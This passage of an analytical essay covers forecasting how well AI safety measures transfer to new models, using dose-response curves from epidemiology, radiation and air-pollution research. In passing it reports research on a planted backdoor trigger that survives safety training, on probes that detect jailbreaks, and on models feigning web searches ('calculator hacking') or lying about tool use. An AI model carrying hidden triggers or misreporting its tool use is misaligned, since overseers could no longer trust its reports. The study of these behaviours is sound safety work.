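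Results from a second earlier system can rule out some of these assumptions. If its baseline rate was 20%, the expected rate with the measure is 4.0% under a constant risk ratio, 4.4% under a constant odds ratio and 12% under a constant difference. A few hundred tests would distinguish 12% from 4%, but an evaluator would need about 10,000 to distinguish 4.0% from 4.4%, even if every other rate were known exactly. The analyst will usually have to choose between the constant risk ratio and the constant odds ratio based on how the measure works, or report both results.

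### Which differences between systems matter

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they apply a trial's result to people who were not in it, such as the population of another country. They call an effect transportable if it can be estimated correctly for the new population from the trial data, perhaps with some adjustment. The two populations may differ in many ways, but the only differences that matter are in characteristics that change the size of the effect, which epidemiologists call effect modifiers.

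An analyst who knows the effect modifier can adjust for it by reweighting. For example, if the safety measure works better in ordinary chat than when the model acts as an agent, and the new system will do more agent tasks, the analyst can weight the earlier chat and agent results by the new system's expected mix of tasks.

| Type of use | Share, earlier system | Share, new system | Rate without the measure | Rate with the measure |
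|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| Agent tasks | 10% | 50% | 28% | 11% |

On the earlier system, these figures average out to the familiar 10% without the measure and 2% with it. For the new system, the analyst keeps the rate for each type of use and changes the shares:

rate in the new system = Σ_z P_new(z) × r_old(z)

Here z is the type of use, P_new(z) is its share in the new system, and r_old(z) is the rate measured on the earlier one. The result is 18% without the measure and 6% with it. An analyst who applied the overall risk ratio of 0.2 to the 18% would predict 3.6%. If the model's behaviour has also changed, the old rates no longer apply, and the analyst can carry over only the ratio within each type of use. Reweighting does not help with a type of use that never occurred on the earlier system.

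The most important conditions for carrying a safety measure's effect over to a new system are that the measure works through the same mechanism there, that users and attackers behave much as before, and that the new system has no feature that changes the effect. There is evidence that each of these conditions can fail.

A safeguard's effect can depend heavily on the attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, reanalysed public data on small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. In the main task, spam detection, all 16 training runs that used a strong automated attack called GCG reduced GCG's success rate to 10% or less. When the training used a weaker attack instead, GCG's success rate did not fall to 10% for classifiers of any size, and the lowest rates were 15–35%. An analyst who had tested those classifiers only against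 the weaker attack could have greatly overestimated their protection.

A safety measure's effect also depends on what the developer knows about the flaw. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, in five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Safety training that included the phrase removed the behaviour within 128 to 256 examples at every size. When the training left out the phrase, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Researchers who test a measure on flaws they planted may therefore find a larger effect than a developer will get on undiscovered flaws.

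An effect can even change direction from one model to another. In the robot planning tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested models with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the share of tasks completed safely by 37.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but lowered it by 4.9 points for Qwen3-235B and 12.5 points for Qwen3-Next-80B. A developer who had seen only the DeepSeek result might well have adopted reasoning as a safety measure for the other two models.

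### From the average effect to the next system

With results from several earlier systems, an analyst can estimate how much the effect varies. In a hierarchical model, each system i has its own true effect θ_i, such as the logarithm of its risk ratio. These effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each measured effect y_i differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation s_i:

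θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

y_i ~ N(θ_i, s_i²)

A confidence interval for μ expresses the uncertainty about the average effect. The developer needs to know the effect on one particular system, the next one, which may be well above or below the average. The prediction interval for that system is

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

where the hats mark estimates, SE is the standard error, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are few systems. The confidence interval leaves out the τ̂² term.

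Suppose a measure had risk ratios of 0.10, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40 on five earlier systems, in tests large enough that random error is negligible. The average ratio (on the logarithmic scale) is 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.38 and a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.96. If a new system has a rate of 40% without the measure, the confidence interval implies a rate between 4% and 15% with it. The prediction interval implies a much wider range, from 2% to 38%, so the measure might have almost no effect on the new system.

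More systems would narrow the prediction interval only up to a point. With 100 earlier systems and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.18–0.22, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.07 to 0.56.

Even these intervals assume that the next system comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so five of them may provide less information than five independent systems. Newer models also tend to be more capable, and if the effect changes with capability, the next system will lie towards one end of the distribution. The analyst can let μ depend on capability, but must then extrapolate a trend. Two preprints from October 2026 test how well such trends hold for safety measures.

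### Predicting a monitor's accuracy on a larger model

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags harmful content. Developers have to train a new probe for each model, so it would help to predict its accuracy in advance. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two kinds of probe on 20 open base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) from five families. They used between 32 and a million labelled examples per probe. The six tasks included spotting false statements, jailbreaks, and harmful requests hidden in data that an agent reads.

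The response is the probe's error, defined as 1 minus the probability that it gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. A probe that guesses has an error of 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

With only D labels, the error is higher. For the more elaborate of the two probes,

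E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For Qwen2.5 models spotting false statements, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters, so its floor is 0.096. With 10,000 labels, the last fraction is 0.11, and the predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11, or about 0.14.

To test these laws, Wu and Wei fitted them to the smallest models in a family (at least three) and predicted the error for the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they predicted the error at every number of labels, only 47% were within 0.02. For models two sizes up, 46% of predictions for one probe and 40% for the other were within 0.02. A tolerance of 0.02 is also quite generous for a probe whose error is 0.05, since the prediction can be off by 40%.

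Error differs so little between neighbouring model sizes that a forecaster could do fairly well by assuming no change. The size law's predictions came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for repeating the error of the largest model so far. The law's advantage grew with the jump in model size. In forecasts from models of up to 3B parameters, both methods came within 0.02 of the measured error for the 7B model 64% of the time. For the 32B and 72B models, the law did so 68% of the time and repetition 23%.

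These tests all stayed within one family, and the constants differ a lot between families. Doubling the size of the model multiplied the probe's error on false statements by 0.76 in one family and by 0.93 in another. If we treat the five families as draws from one distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth runs from about 0.65 to 1.09, so the error in a new family might not fall with size. Part of that spread is estimation error, since one family had only two sizes and another three. The error did fall with size in every family that Wu and Wei probed. A new generation from the same developer can also behave like a new family. A probe on an 8B model would get halfway from guessing to its error floor with about 1,200 labels in Qwen2.5 but only 140 in its successor Qwen3.5. A developer that planned from the older generation would have collected more than eight times as many labels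 as it needed.

The laws were also fitted on base models, while developers monitor finished assistants. When Wu and Wei tested the simpler probe on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, these laws overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. Overestimating is the cautious direction, but the average gap was several times the 0.02 tolerance. When they fitted the laws to the smaller assistants instead, all four predictions at the largest number of labels came within 0.02.

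Some newer models have no obvious size, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word. One such model in the Qwen3.5 family has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The law predicts an error of 0.028 from the total parameter count and 0.089 from the active count, and the measured error was 0.044. The results also do not cover attackers who adapt to the probe, because the jailbreaks in the test data came from public templates and simple codes.

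### Predicting how much correction a larger model needs

Canale asks how the effort needed to correct a model grows with its size. The "alignment burden" is the amount of data or compute that a given method needs to bring a risk below a fixed target. It follows a power law:

B(N) = a × N^α

If the resources available for safety grow in proportion to N, the correction takes up a shrinking share of them when the exponent α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

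Canale measured these exponents in a preregistered pilot on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B. Each model received light additional training until it met the target. The targets were at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky answers to questions about dispositions such as power-seeking, and, for sycophancy, at most 55% agreement with the user's stated opinion.

| Risk | Exponent (compute) | Interval | Compute for a model ten times larger |
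|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 8 times |

The intervals account for the pilot testing several risks at once. Canale classifies sycophancy as undetermined because its interval is compatible with anything from 3 to 19 times as much compute for a model ten times larger.

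The exponent for false answers depends on how the target is defined. Before any correction, the rate of false answers was 53% in the smallest model and 12% in the largest, so the largest was already close to the 10% target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57. Most of the large models' apparent advantage seems to have come from their lower starting rates. The exponent for risky dispositions hardly changed, because their starting rate was similar at every model size.

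Canale also proves that power laws fitted on small models can understate the burden on large ones. Suppose the total burden is 4N^0.2 + N^1.2, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. The burden is 5 units for a 1B model and 22 for a 10B model, so a power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.65 and predicts about 98 units at 100B, but the true value is 261. The term with the larger exponent makes up a growing share of the total, so the slope on logarithmic scales keeps rising. Canale shows that the slope rises at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents, each weighted by its current share of the burden, so the slope is constant only if all the exponents are equal.

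The proof holds for any sum of power laws with positive coefficients and fixed exponents, but real risks may not add up this way. In the pilot, training against false answers also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, so correcting both would presumably take less than the sum of what each takes alone. A risk that levels off or disappears in large models could reverse the direction of the error.

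The pilot shows signs of a rising slope. In an exploratory analysis, the slope at 72B was about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky dispositions, though the margins of error were wide. A developer who extrapolated the exponents of −0.05 and 0.48 to a much larger model could badly underestimate the work needed. In a second preregistered study, on five sizes of Qwen3 up to 14B, both exponents were again below 1. But the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20, which includes 1.

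Both studies used one training method per risk and two-choice questions, so a model may have partly learned the format. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 distinct questions. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

### Testing the method on the latest system

Backtesting means hiding the latest system's results, predicting them from those of older systems, and measuring the error. The analyst fixes the dose, the curve and the transfer assumption in advance, and uses only data that existed before the hidden system came out. The analyst then repeats the procedure with the second-latest system hidden, and so on. The errors mean little until the analyst compares them with those of a naive forecast, usually one that predicts no change.

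Canale ran two checks of this kind, hiding the largest model instead of the latest. With the spam classifiers, the prediction interval for the hidden model contained the results of both runs. For sycophancy, the single run of the 72B model needed far more training than forecast from the smaller models. Canale then added two runs with different random seeds, and both fell inside the predicted range. The hidden system's result is a noisy measurement, so evaluators should repeat the measurement before they reject a forecast.

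*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) includes a backtest by release date, which predicts a new model's benchmark scores from those of 20 to 35 older models and a few of the new model's own scores. For eight models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, all now old, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one score from the new model and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. A few measurements on a new system would probably also improve a forecast of a safety measure's effect, though the backtest covered only benchmark scores.

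A short record of success is weak evidence that an analyst's intervals are reliable. If the analyst's 95% intervals actually contain the true value only 70% of the time, there is still a 17% chance that they will contain it for five hidden systems in a row. Few developers have many more than five comparable releases.

OpenAI has run the most informative backtests on a commercial product, using its method of replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues compared this method with, among other methods, a simple dose-response calculation. For each of nine categories of forbidden content, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, between earlier GPT-5 models' scores on OpenAI's hard test prompts and their rates of violations in real use, then used the line to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Replaying conversations gave a better forecast in six of the nine categories.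 Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. These results are discouraging for estimating risk from a curve fitted to test scores, although the line was fitted to three earlier models at most.

The replay method's errors are relevant to the condition that users behave as before. The GPT-5.4 forecast that was 21 times too low concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the results. They concluded that most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the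 change in users' conversations since the previous model would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

Older conversations are a weaker basis for forecasts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, with five recent OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent tasks, such as lying about tool use, than for the rest. People rarely used chatbots as agents in those years, so the data contain few relevant conversations to reweight.

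An agent's environment is harder to reproduce because a replayed task may depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses in coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A second model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and similar information.

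OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company now uses the method alongside targeted tests before a release. The method forecasts the rate of misbehaviour in the system as released, but a backtest of a safety measure requires two rates for the hidden system, one with the measure and one without. For an output filter, the developer could record what the model wrote before the filter acted, which would give both rates without exposing anyone to extra risk. For safety training, it could keep a copy of the model from before the training and replay the same conversations with both versions. Comparing the ratio of the two rates with the ratio from earlier releases would test the transfer assumption directly.

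## How the shape of the curve changes the predicted risk

Even if the new system follows the same dose-response curve as the earlier ones, analysts know that curve only at the doses someone has tested. At other doses, the prediction depends on the functional form they assume.

In an invented example, the dose is the number of detailed harmful answers that a test user can get from a system in a day, and the response is the share of test users who then complete a dangerous task. Tests of two earlier systems found that 2% of users succeeded at a dose of 4 and 8% at a dose of 8. The new system has a dose of 12. Its developer is considering a filter that would lower the dose to 6 and a stricter one that would lower it to 2, and wants to know what share of users would succeed with each.

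### The main forms and what they assume

| Form | Formula | Effect of more dose |
|---|---|---|
| Linear without threshold | f(d) = c + b × d | Each unit adds the same risk |
| Threshold-linear | f(d) = b × max(0, d − t) | No effect up to t, then each unit adds the same risk |
| Power law | f(d) = a × d^p | Doubling the dose multiplies the risk by 2^p |
| Exponential | f(d) = a × e^(b × d) | Each unit multiplies the risk by the same factor |
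| Logistic | f(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β × d))) | Each unit multiplies the odds by the same factor |
| Saturating (Hill) | f(d) = M × d^h / (K^h + d^h) | The risk levels off at M |
| Non-monotone | for example, f(d) = c − b × d + a × d² | The risk falls and then rises, or the reverse |

The dose is d, the risk at zero dose is c, and the threshold is t. In the Hill curve, K is the dose at which the risk reaches half its ceiling M, and h sets how steeply the curve rises. The remaining letters are constants that the analyst fits to data.

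A straight line without a threshold makes sense when each unit of dose adds a separate small chance of harm, as when each harmful answer is equally likely to contain the one fact that an attacker lacks. A threshold makes sense when something prevents small doses from causing harm. For example, if a team of reviewers can check 50 flagged conversations a day and stops every harmful one it sees, flagged conversations can cause harm only on days when there are more than 50.

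A power law can arise when an attacker must complete several steps. If a task has two independent steps and the chance of completing each is proportional to the dose, the chance of completing both is proportional to the square of the dose. A measure that halves the dose then cuts the risk to a quarter, or to an eighth if there are three such steps. An exponential curve fits harm that builds on itself, for example when each answer helps the user to make better use of the next. This curve predicts some risk even at zero dose, which is realistic if some people succeed without help. It also has no ceiling, so it must overstate the risk above some dose.

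The logistic curve describes users who differ in how much help they need. If most need a moderate amount and a few need very little or very much, the share who succeed rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as help increases. At low risks, the logistic and exponential curves are nearly the same, because multiplying small odds by a factor multiplies the risk by almost the same factor.

A saturating curve levels off because something other than the dose limits the harm. If only 10% of test users have the manual skill that the task requires, more advice cannot raise the success rate above 10%. Pharmacologists use the Hill curve for drugs whose effect stops increasing once they occupy all their receptors. A non-monotone curve requires two opposing effects. For example, a slightly stricter chatbot might prevent some harm, while a much stricter one might drive users to a tool with no safeguards.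 Parikh and colleagues raised the possibility of such curves for AI use, and at least one randomised trial has measured one.

The dose-response curve for a population may have a different shape from the curves for the individuals in it. Suppose every user needs a fixed number of answers to succeed, and this number is spread evenly from 0 to 20 across users. Then 5% of users succeed with one answer, 10% with two and 15% with three, so the population's curve is a straight line through zero even though each user has a sharp threshold. White, Cote and colleagues (2008), in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, give this as one reason why studies of lead, ozone and secondhand smoke show no evident threshold in human populations, although some of the underlying biology is nonlinear.

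Another reason White and colleagues give for assuming no threshold is background exposure. If further help only makes a difference after a user has three answers, and the user can already get three from web searches and rival chatbots, the first answer from the new system has its full effect. White and colleagues' paper reports on a workshop of 17 experts on low doses of pollutants. Almost all participants preferred a straight line without a threshold as the default when extrapolating to low doses. A small minority had reservations because the body can repair some damage.

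### Four curves through the same two points

A straight line through zero cannot fit the invented example, because doubling the dose from 4 to 8 quadrupled the response. But at least four other curves pass through both points.

| Curve | Formula (in %) | Dose 2 | Dose 4 (measured) | Dose 6 | Dose 8 (measured) | Dose 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-linear | 1.5d − 4, or zero below 2.67 | 0% | 2% | 5.0% | 8% | 14% |
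| Power law | 0.125 × d² | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5% | 8% | 18% |
| Exponential | 0.5 × 4^(d/4) | 1.0% | 2% | 4.0% | 8% | 32% |
| Logistic | 100 / (1 + e^(5.34 − 0.362d)) | 0.98% | 2% | 4.0% | 8% | 27% |

The first filter would bring the dose to 6, which lies between the two measured doses. The four curves give success rates of 4.0% to 5.0% there, a difference too small to affect most decisions. At dose 12, the highest prediction is more than twice the lowest. At dose 2, the predictions range from 0% to 1.0%. If the developer has set a limit of 0.75%, the stricter filter would meet it under the threshold-linear and power curves but not under the exponential and logistic curves. The two measured points keep the curves close together only inside the tested range.

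The benefit of a measure can be very uncertain even when the residual risk is not. Lowering the dose from 12 to 6 removes 9 percentage points of risk on the threshold-linear curve and 28 points on the exponential one, although both curves give nearly the same residual risk. A developer could use any of the four curves if it only has to show that the residual risk is below 6%, but to weigh the filter's cost against the harm it prevents, it needs to know the risk at dose 12, where nobody has taken a measurement.

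No single curve is the most cautious choice at every dose. The exponential curve gives the highest risk at doses 2 and 12 and the lowest at dose 6. If two curves pass through the same two points, the one that bends upward more sharply will generally lie lower between the points and higher on either side. Most of the workshop participants favoured a default of drawing a straight line from the lowest observed response down to zero. That line would give a risk of 1.0% at dose 2, so the stricter filter would fail the 0.75% limit under that rule too.

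An analyst can rule out some extrapolations because they give impossible values. At dose 16, the exponential curve predicts a success rate of 128%, while the logistic curve predicts 61%. The exponential curve must therefore be wrong somewhere below dose 16, but the data do not show where. The analyst can average the four predictions or report their full range, but neither replaces the missing measurements.

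### Steep stretches and plateaus

The harm a safety measure prevents depends on how steep the curve is over the doses it removes. A small cut in dose on a steep stretch prevents more harm than even a large cut on a plateau.

A fifth curve through the same two points, a Hill curve with a ceiling of 10%, makes the contrast clear:

f(d) = 10 × d⁴ / (1024 + d⁴)

At dose 12 this curve has almost reached its ceiling, with a success rate of 9.5%. A measure that lowered the dose from 12 to 11 would reduce the rate by 0.2 percentage points on this curve, compared with 1.5 points on the threshold-linear curve, 2.9 on the power curve, 6.5 on the logistic and 9.4 on the exponential. All five curves fit the data from the earlier systems perfectly, but the largest estimated reduction is about 50 times the smallest.

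On a plateau, measures that look useless individually can work well together. Suppose the developer has two safeguards that each lower the dose by 4. On the Hill curve, either one alone brings the dose from 12 to 8 and cuts the success rate from 9.5% to 8%, a reduction of 1.5 points. Both together bring the dose to 4 and the success rate to 2%, a reduction of 7.5 points. On the exponential curve, either one alone removes 24 of the 32 points, and adding the second removes only 6 more. Adding up the separate effects on that curve would give 48 points, more than the total risk of 32.

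A plateau also explains why halving the chance of harm per use made so little difference over 1,000 uses in the earlier example. Evaluators who cut the dose by a large amount and saw that harm did not fall might wrongly conclude that the dose does not matter.

### Why a good fit rarely settles the form

With results from only two earlier systems, goodness of fit can't show which form is right, because many curves with two adjustable constants pass through both points exactly. A third system with a dose of 6 would help little unless it were tested many times. Even if the analyst knew both curves exactly, telling a risk of 5% from one of 4% would take more than 3,000 tests by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Telling the exponential curve from the logistic one at dose 6 would take more than 1.5 million.

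At dose 12, about 40 tests would distinguish the threshold-linear prediction of 14% from the exponential prediction of 32%, and about 700 would distinguish the exponential curve from the logistic one. A few measurements at an extreme dose are therefore more useful for telling the curves apart than thousands at middle doses. Evaluators may be able to create an extreme dose, for example by testing an earlier model with all its safeguards off.

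With 5,000 tests at each of the doses already tested, 4 and 8, the 95% interval for the new system's unprotected risk would be about 12–16% on the threshold-linear curve and 24–42% on the exponential curve. More tests at those doses would narrow both intervals but not bring them closer together. An analyst who reported only one interval would account for sampling error but omit the larger uncertainty about the curve's shape.

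A control group without access to any AI system can also help, because the curves differ at dose zero. The threshold-linear and power curves give a success rate of zero there, and the exponential and logistic curves give about 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.5%, a group of 600 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A success would rule out the power curve in the table, but not a power curve with an added constant for background risk.

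How the harm arises is a better guide to which curve to use than how closely each curve fits the data. White and colleagues describe a proposal to sort pollutants into a few broad groups, such as those whose damage the body can reverse and those that cause a small number of irreversible events, and to develop a standard curve for each group. The workshop participants thought this use of biology was promising but expected it to take a long time, and at least one doubted that practical models would come in the foreseeable future. The task may be easier for AI developers because they can record where test users get stuck and how many steps each one completes, which is evidence about whether the harm needs one lucky answer or several successes in a row.

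### Testing a claim that there is no safe dose

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) draws a strong conclusion about the shape of a dose-response curve from a weak test. Fukui, a psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten AI agents living in a facility where events escalate into sexual coercion and enforced silence. The dose was the share of agents given a safety prompt, which told them to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui wanted to know whether the prompt itself causes harm.

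Fukui counted keywords to compute two indices, "collective pathology" and "dissociation". Both rise with private monologue. The pathology index also rises with sexual content and falls with protective speech, while the reverse is true of the dissociation index. In a first study of 150 runs, giving every agent the prompt lowered the pathology index in English from 1.27 to −1.22 but raised it in Japanese from −0.52 to 1.00. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire". In a second study of 1,174 runs in 16 languages, dissociation rose with the share of prompted agents in every language except German.

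Fukui looked for a threshold in the second study by comparing a straight line with a line that could bend where 50% of the agents were prompted. He judged them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favors a close fit and adds a two-point penalty for each extra constant. He had specified in advance that the bent line's score had to be better by more than 2 points for him to prefer it. It was 1.5 points better for pathology and 1.9 points worse for dissociation. He concluded that "There is no safe dose" and that dissociation grows in proportion to the share of prompted agents, which rules out a harmless range.

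After the penalty for its extra constant, the bent line leads by 1.5 points, which means that the data favour it over the straight line by about two to one (e^0.75 ≈ 2.1). This falls short of Fukui's requirement for a bend, but it does not support a straight line.

The −1.9 is more informative. A bend that added nothing to the fit would score −2, so the dissociation data show practically no sign of a bend at 50%. But a safe dose could easily lie below 50%, and the second study tested no shares between 0% and 30%. If dissociation had stayed flat up to 20% and then risen in a straight line, the average at each tested share would have differed from the best straight line by at most about 9% of the total rise. Judging by Fukui's reported precision, the random error in each average was about 10% of the total rise, so he could easily have missed a safe range extending to 20%.

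The first study did test a share of 20%, but with only 15 runs per language at each share. In Japanese, the pathology index rose by 0.18 between 0% and 20%, which is far too small a change to distinguish from chance because the standard deviation across individual runs was 1.3 to 2.2. In English, the index fell more steeply over that interval than over any other, so a low dose seemed to help.

Combining 16 languages could also hide thresholds. If each language had its own threshold at a different share, the average could look almost straight, for the same reason that individual thresholds disappear in a population. The index is a bigger problem because it counts both protective speech and the absence of sexual content as dissociation, so a prompt that did exactly what its designer wanted would raise it. The results are good evidence that a safety prompt tested in English can have different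 effects in other languages, but they do not show that every dose of it is harmful.

### Radiation at low doses

Scientists have argued for decades over the linear no-threshold model that radiation regulators use, because direct observation cannot settle what happens at low doses. Some favour a threshold, arguing that cells can repair small amounts of damage. Others defend hormesis, a non-monotone curve on which small doses are beneficial. Still others argue that the curve is steeper at low doses than the linear model assumes.

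Suppose a dose of 1,000 millisieverts causes a fatal cancer in 5% of people, and a million people each receive 1 millisievert. A straight dose-response line through zero predicts 50 deaths, and a curve with a threshold at 100 millisieverts predicts none. If 200,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, that number could vary by about 800 in either direction by chance, so nobody could detect 50 extra deaths by counting. A safety measure that prevented the exposure would save 50 lives or none, depending on the assumed curve.

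Expert bodies have reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2005, France's Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine doubted that the straight line was valid below 100 millisieverts. The US National Academies concluded at about the same time that even low doses probably carry some risk. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the line, but a 2025 presidential order proposed replacing it with fixed limits.

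The International Commission on Radiological Protection accepts the straight line as a prudent basis for protecting people, but advises against using it to predict a number of deaths by multiplying very small doses by very large populations. The same distinction would be useful for AI. Assuming a straight line may justify requiring a safeguard against a small risk to many users, without being a good basis for claiming that the safeguard prevented 50 incidents.

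### Fine-particle air pollution

Air pollution researchers have much more data, yet their estimates still changed greatly when they changed the curve. The dose is the concentration of PM2.5, particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres across, in micrograms per cubic metre of air. For years, nearly all the studies that followed large groups of people came from places with concentrations below 35. The average in 2015 was 57.5 in China and 74 in India, so estimates of deaths there depended on extrapolating the curve.

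Burnett, Pope and colleagues (2014), in *An Integrated Risk Function for Estimating the Global Burden of Disease*, filled the gap with data on smoking, secondhand smoke and smoky indoor stoves. They converted each source into an equivalent outdoor concentration, and counted one cigarette as equal to breathing air with 667 micrograms per cubic metre for a day. The curve has a saturating form:

relative risk = 1 + π × (1 − e^(−φ × z^δ))

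where z is the concentration above a baseline, and π (here a fitted constant, not the number 3.14) sets the ceiling. Smokers inhale vastly more particles than people in polluted cities, but their risk of heart disease and stroke is not proportionately higher. Including them therefore made the curve flatten at high concentrations. The method requires a particle to do the same damage whatever its source, which is one of the conditions Chan and colleagues set for the potential impact fraction.

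Four years later, Burnett, Chen and colleagues built a new curve from studies of outdoor air alone. *Global estimates of mortality associated with long-term exposure* (2018) combined data on 41 groups of people from 16 countries, including Chinese men who had lived with concentrations of up to 84. The new curve is steep at low concentrations and then rises in a nearly straight line. The team applied the old and new curves to the same pollution levels and death rates.

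| Deaths avoided worldwide in 2015 | Earlier curve, five causes of death | New curve, same five causes | New curve, nearly all diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All excess PM2.5 removed | 4.0 million | 6.9 million | 8.9 million |
| PM2.5 reduced by 20% | 0.45 million | 1.28 million | 1.44 million |

The estimated total more than doubled, from 4.0 to 8.9 million deaths, but the new curve accounts for only part of the increase. It raised the estimate for the same five causes of death by 72%, and counting more diseases added the remaining 2.0 million.

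The choice of curve made a bigger difference to the estimated benefit of a partial clean-up, which is closer to what a safety measure does. For the same five causes of death, a 20% reduction prevents 2.8 times as many deaths under the new curve as under the old one. The ratio is about 3 in China and India, where the old curve had flattened and a government relying on it would have concluded that modest improvements achieved little. In Canada and the United States, the ratio is 1.4.

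The new curve also depends on assumptions. When the team left out the Chinese men, its estimates of national death rates fell by 14% on average. For concentrations above the observed range, the researchers chose a curve that rises more and more slowly, to limit the size of predictions they had no data to check. AI analysts have to make a similar choice whenever a new model is more capable than any they have tested, and they should state it as openly.

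Other estimates have been well below 8.9 million. *Estimates and 25-year trends of the global burden of disease*, which used the earlier type of curve, put the deaths in 2015 at 4.2 million. A later round of the same project gave 2.9 million, a drop that *The role of burden of disease assessment in tracking progress* attributes largely to a correction for deaths counted under both outdoor and household pollution. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) gives 4.9 million for 2023. These figures cover different years and use different exposure data, so the curve explains only some of the variation.

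Researchers also disagree about the curve's shape at the low concentrations now common in rich countries. Three very large studies found that deaths rise with PM2.5 even at these levels. The American study found an almost straight line, while the Canadian and European studies found supra-linear curves, which are steeper at low concentrations than at high ones. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels*, an overview of the three studies, suggests that further reductions could bring larger benefits than people had expected.

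COMEAP, the committee that advises the British government on air pollution, was more cautious. Its *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025) examined a combined curve from eight groups of people. Some of the individual curves flattened at high concentrations, others were S-shaped, and one was nearly straight. COMEAP doubted that the combined curve described any of the eight groups well, and noted that a straight line also fit within the curve's margin of error. It therefore recommended keeping the linear assumption until researchers understand why the curves differ. Analysts who pool results from several AI models should be similarly cautious, because the average curve may fit none of them.

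The committee also said only that evidence for a threshold is lacking, not that no level of pollution is safe. The combined curve rises from the lowest concentration the studies observed, about 4 micrograms per cubic metre. The committee had a stronger basis than Fukui, because the researchers had measured deaths at the low doses in question.

The choice of curve affects who benefits from a clean-up. If the curve is supra-linear, removing one microgram from fairly clean air prevents more deaths per person than removing one from dirty air. COMEAP warns that policies based on such a curve could favour places that are already clean and so widen inequalities, although it expects the practical effect in Britain to be small because clean air usually costs more to improve. A developer could face a similar choice between a safeguard that slightly reduces the dose for millions of casual users and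 one that greatly reduces it for a few persistent users. The safeguard for casual users may prevent more harm if the curve flattens early, while the one for persistent users probably will if the curve is exponential or has a threshold.

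## Curves measured in randomised trials

Curves drawn from usage records are hard to trust because people choose how much they use an AI system. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours may already have been lonely, so the records mix the effects of the chatbot and the loneliness. Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers assign the doses at random. They need several doses to trace the shape of a curve, since comparing people with and without the system gives only a single difference. A large trial of friendly chatbots assigned five doses, and the best-known trial of AI help in a biology laboratory assigned two.

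### Setting the dose inside the model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how people respond to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. They varied the strength of a trait they call relationship-seeking. A model with this trait jokes, simulates emotions, claims to have lived experiences, and tells the user more about itself over time. The researchers trained a steering vector for the trait, multiplied it by a dose d, and added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an old open model. At d = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

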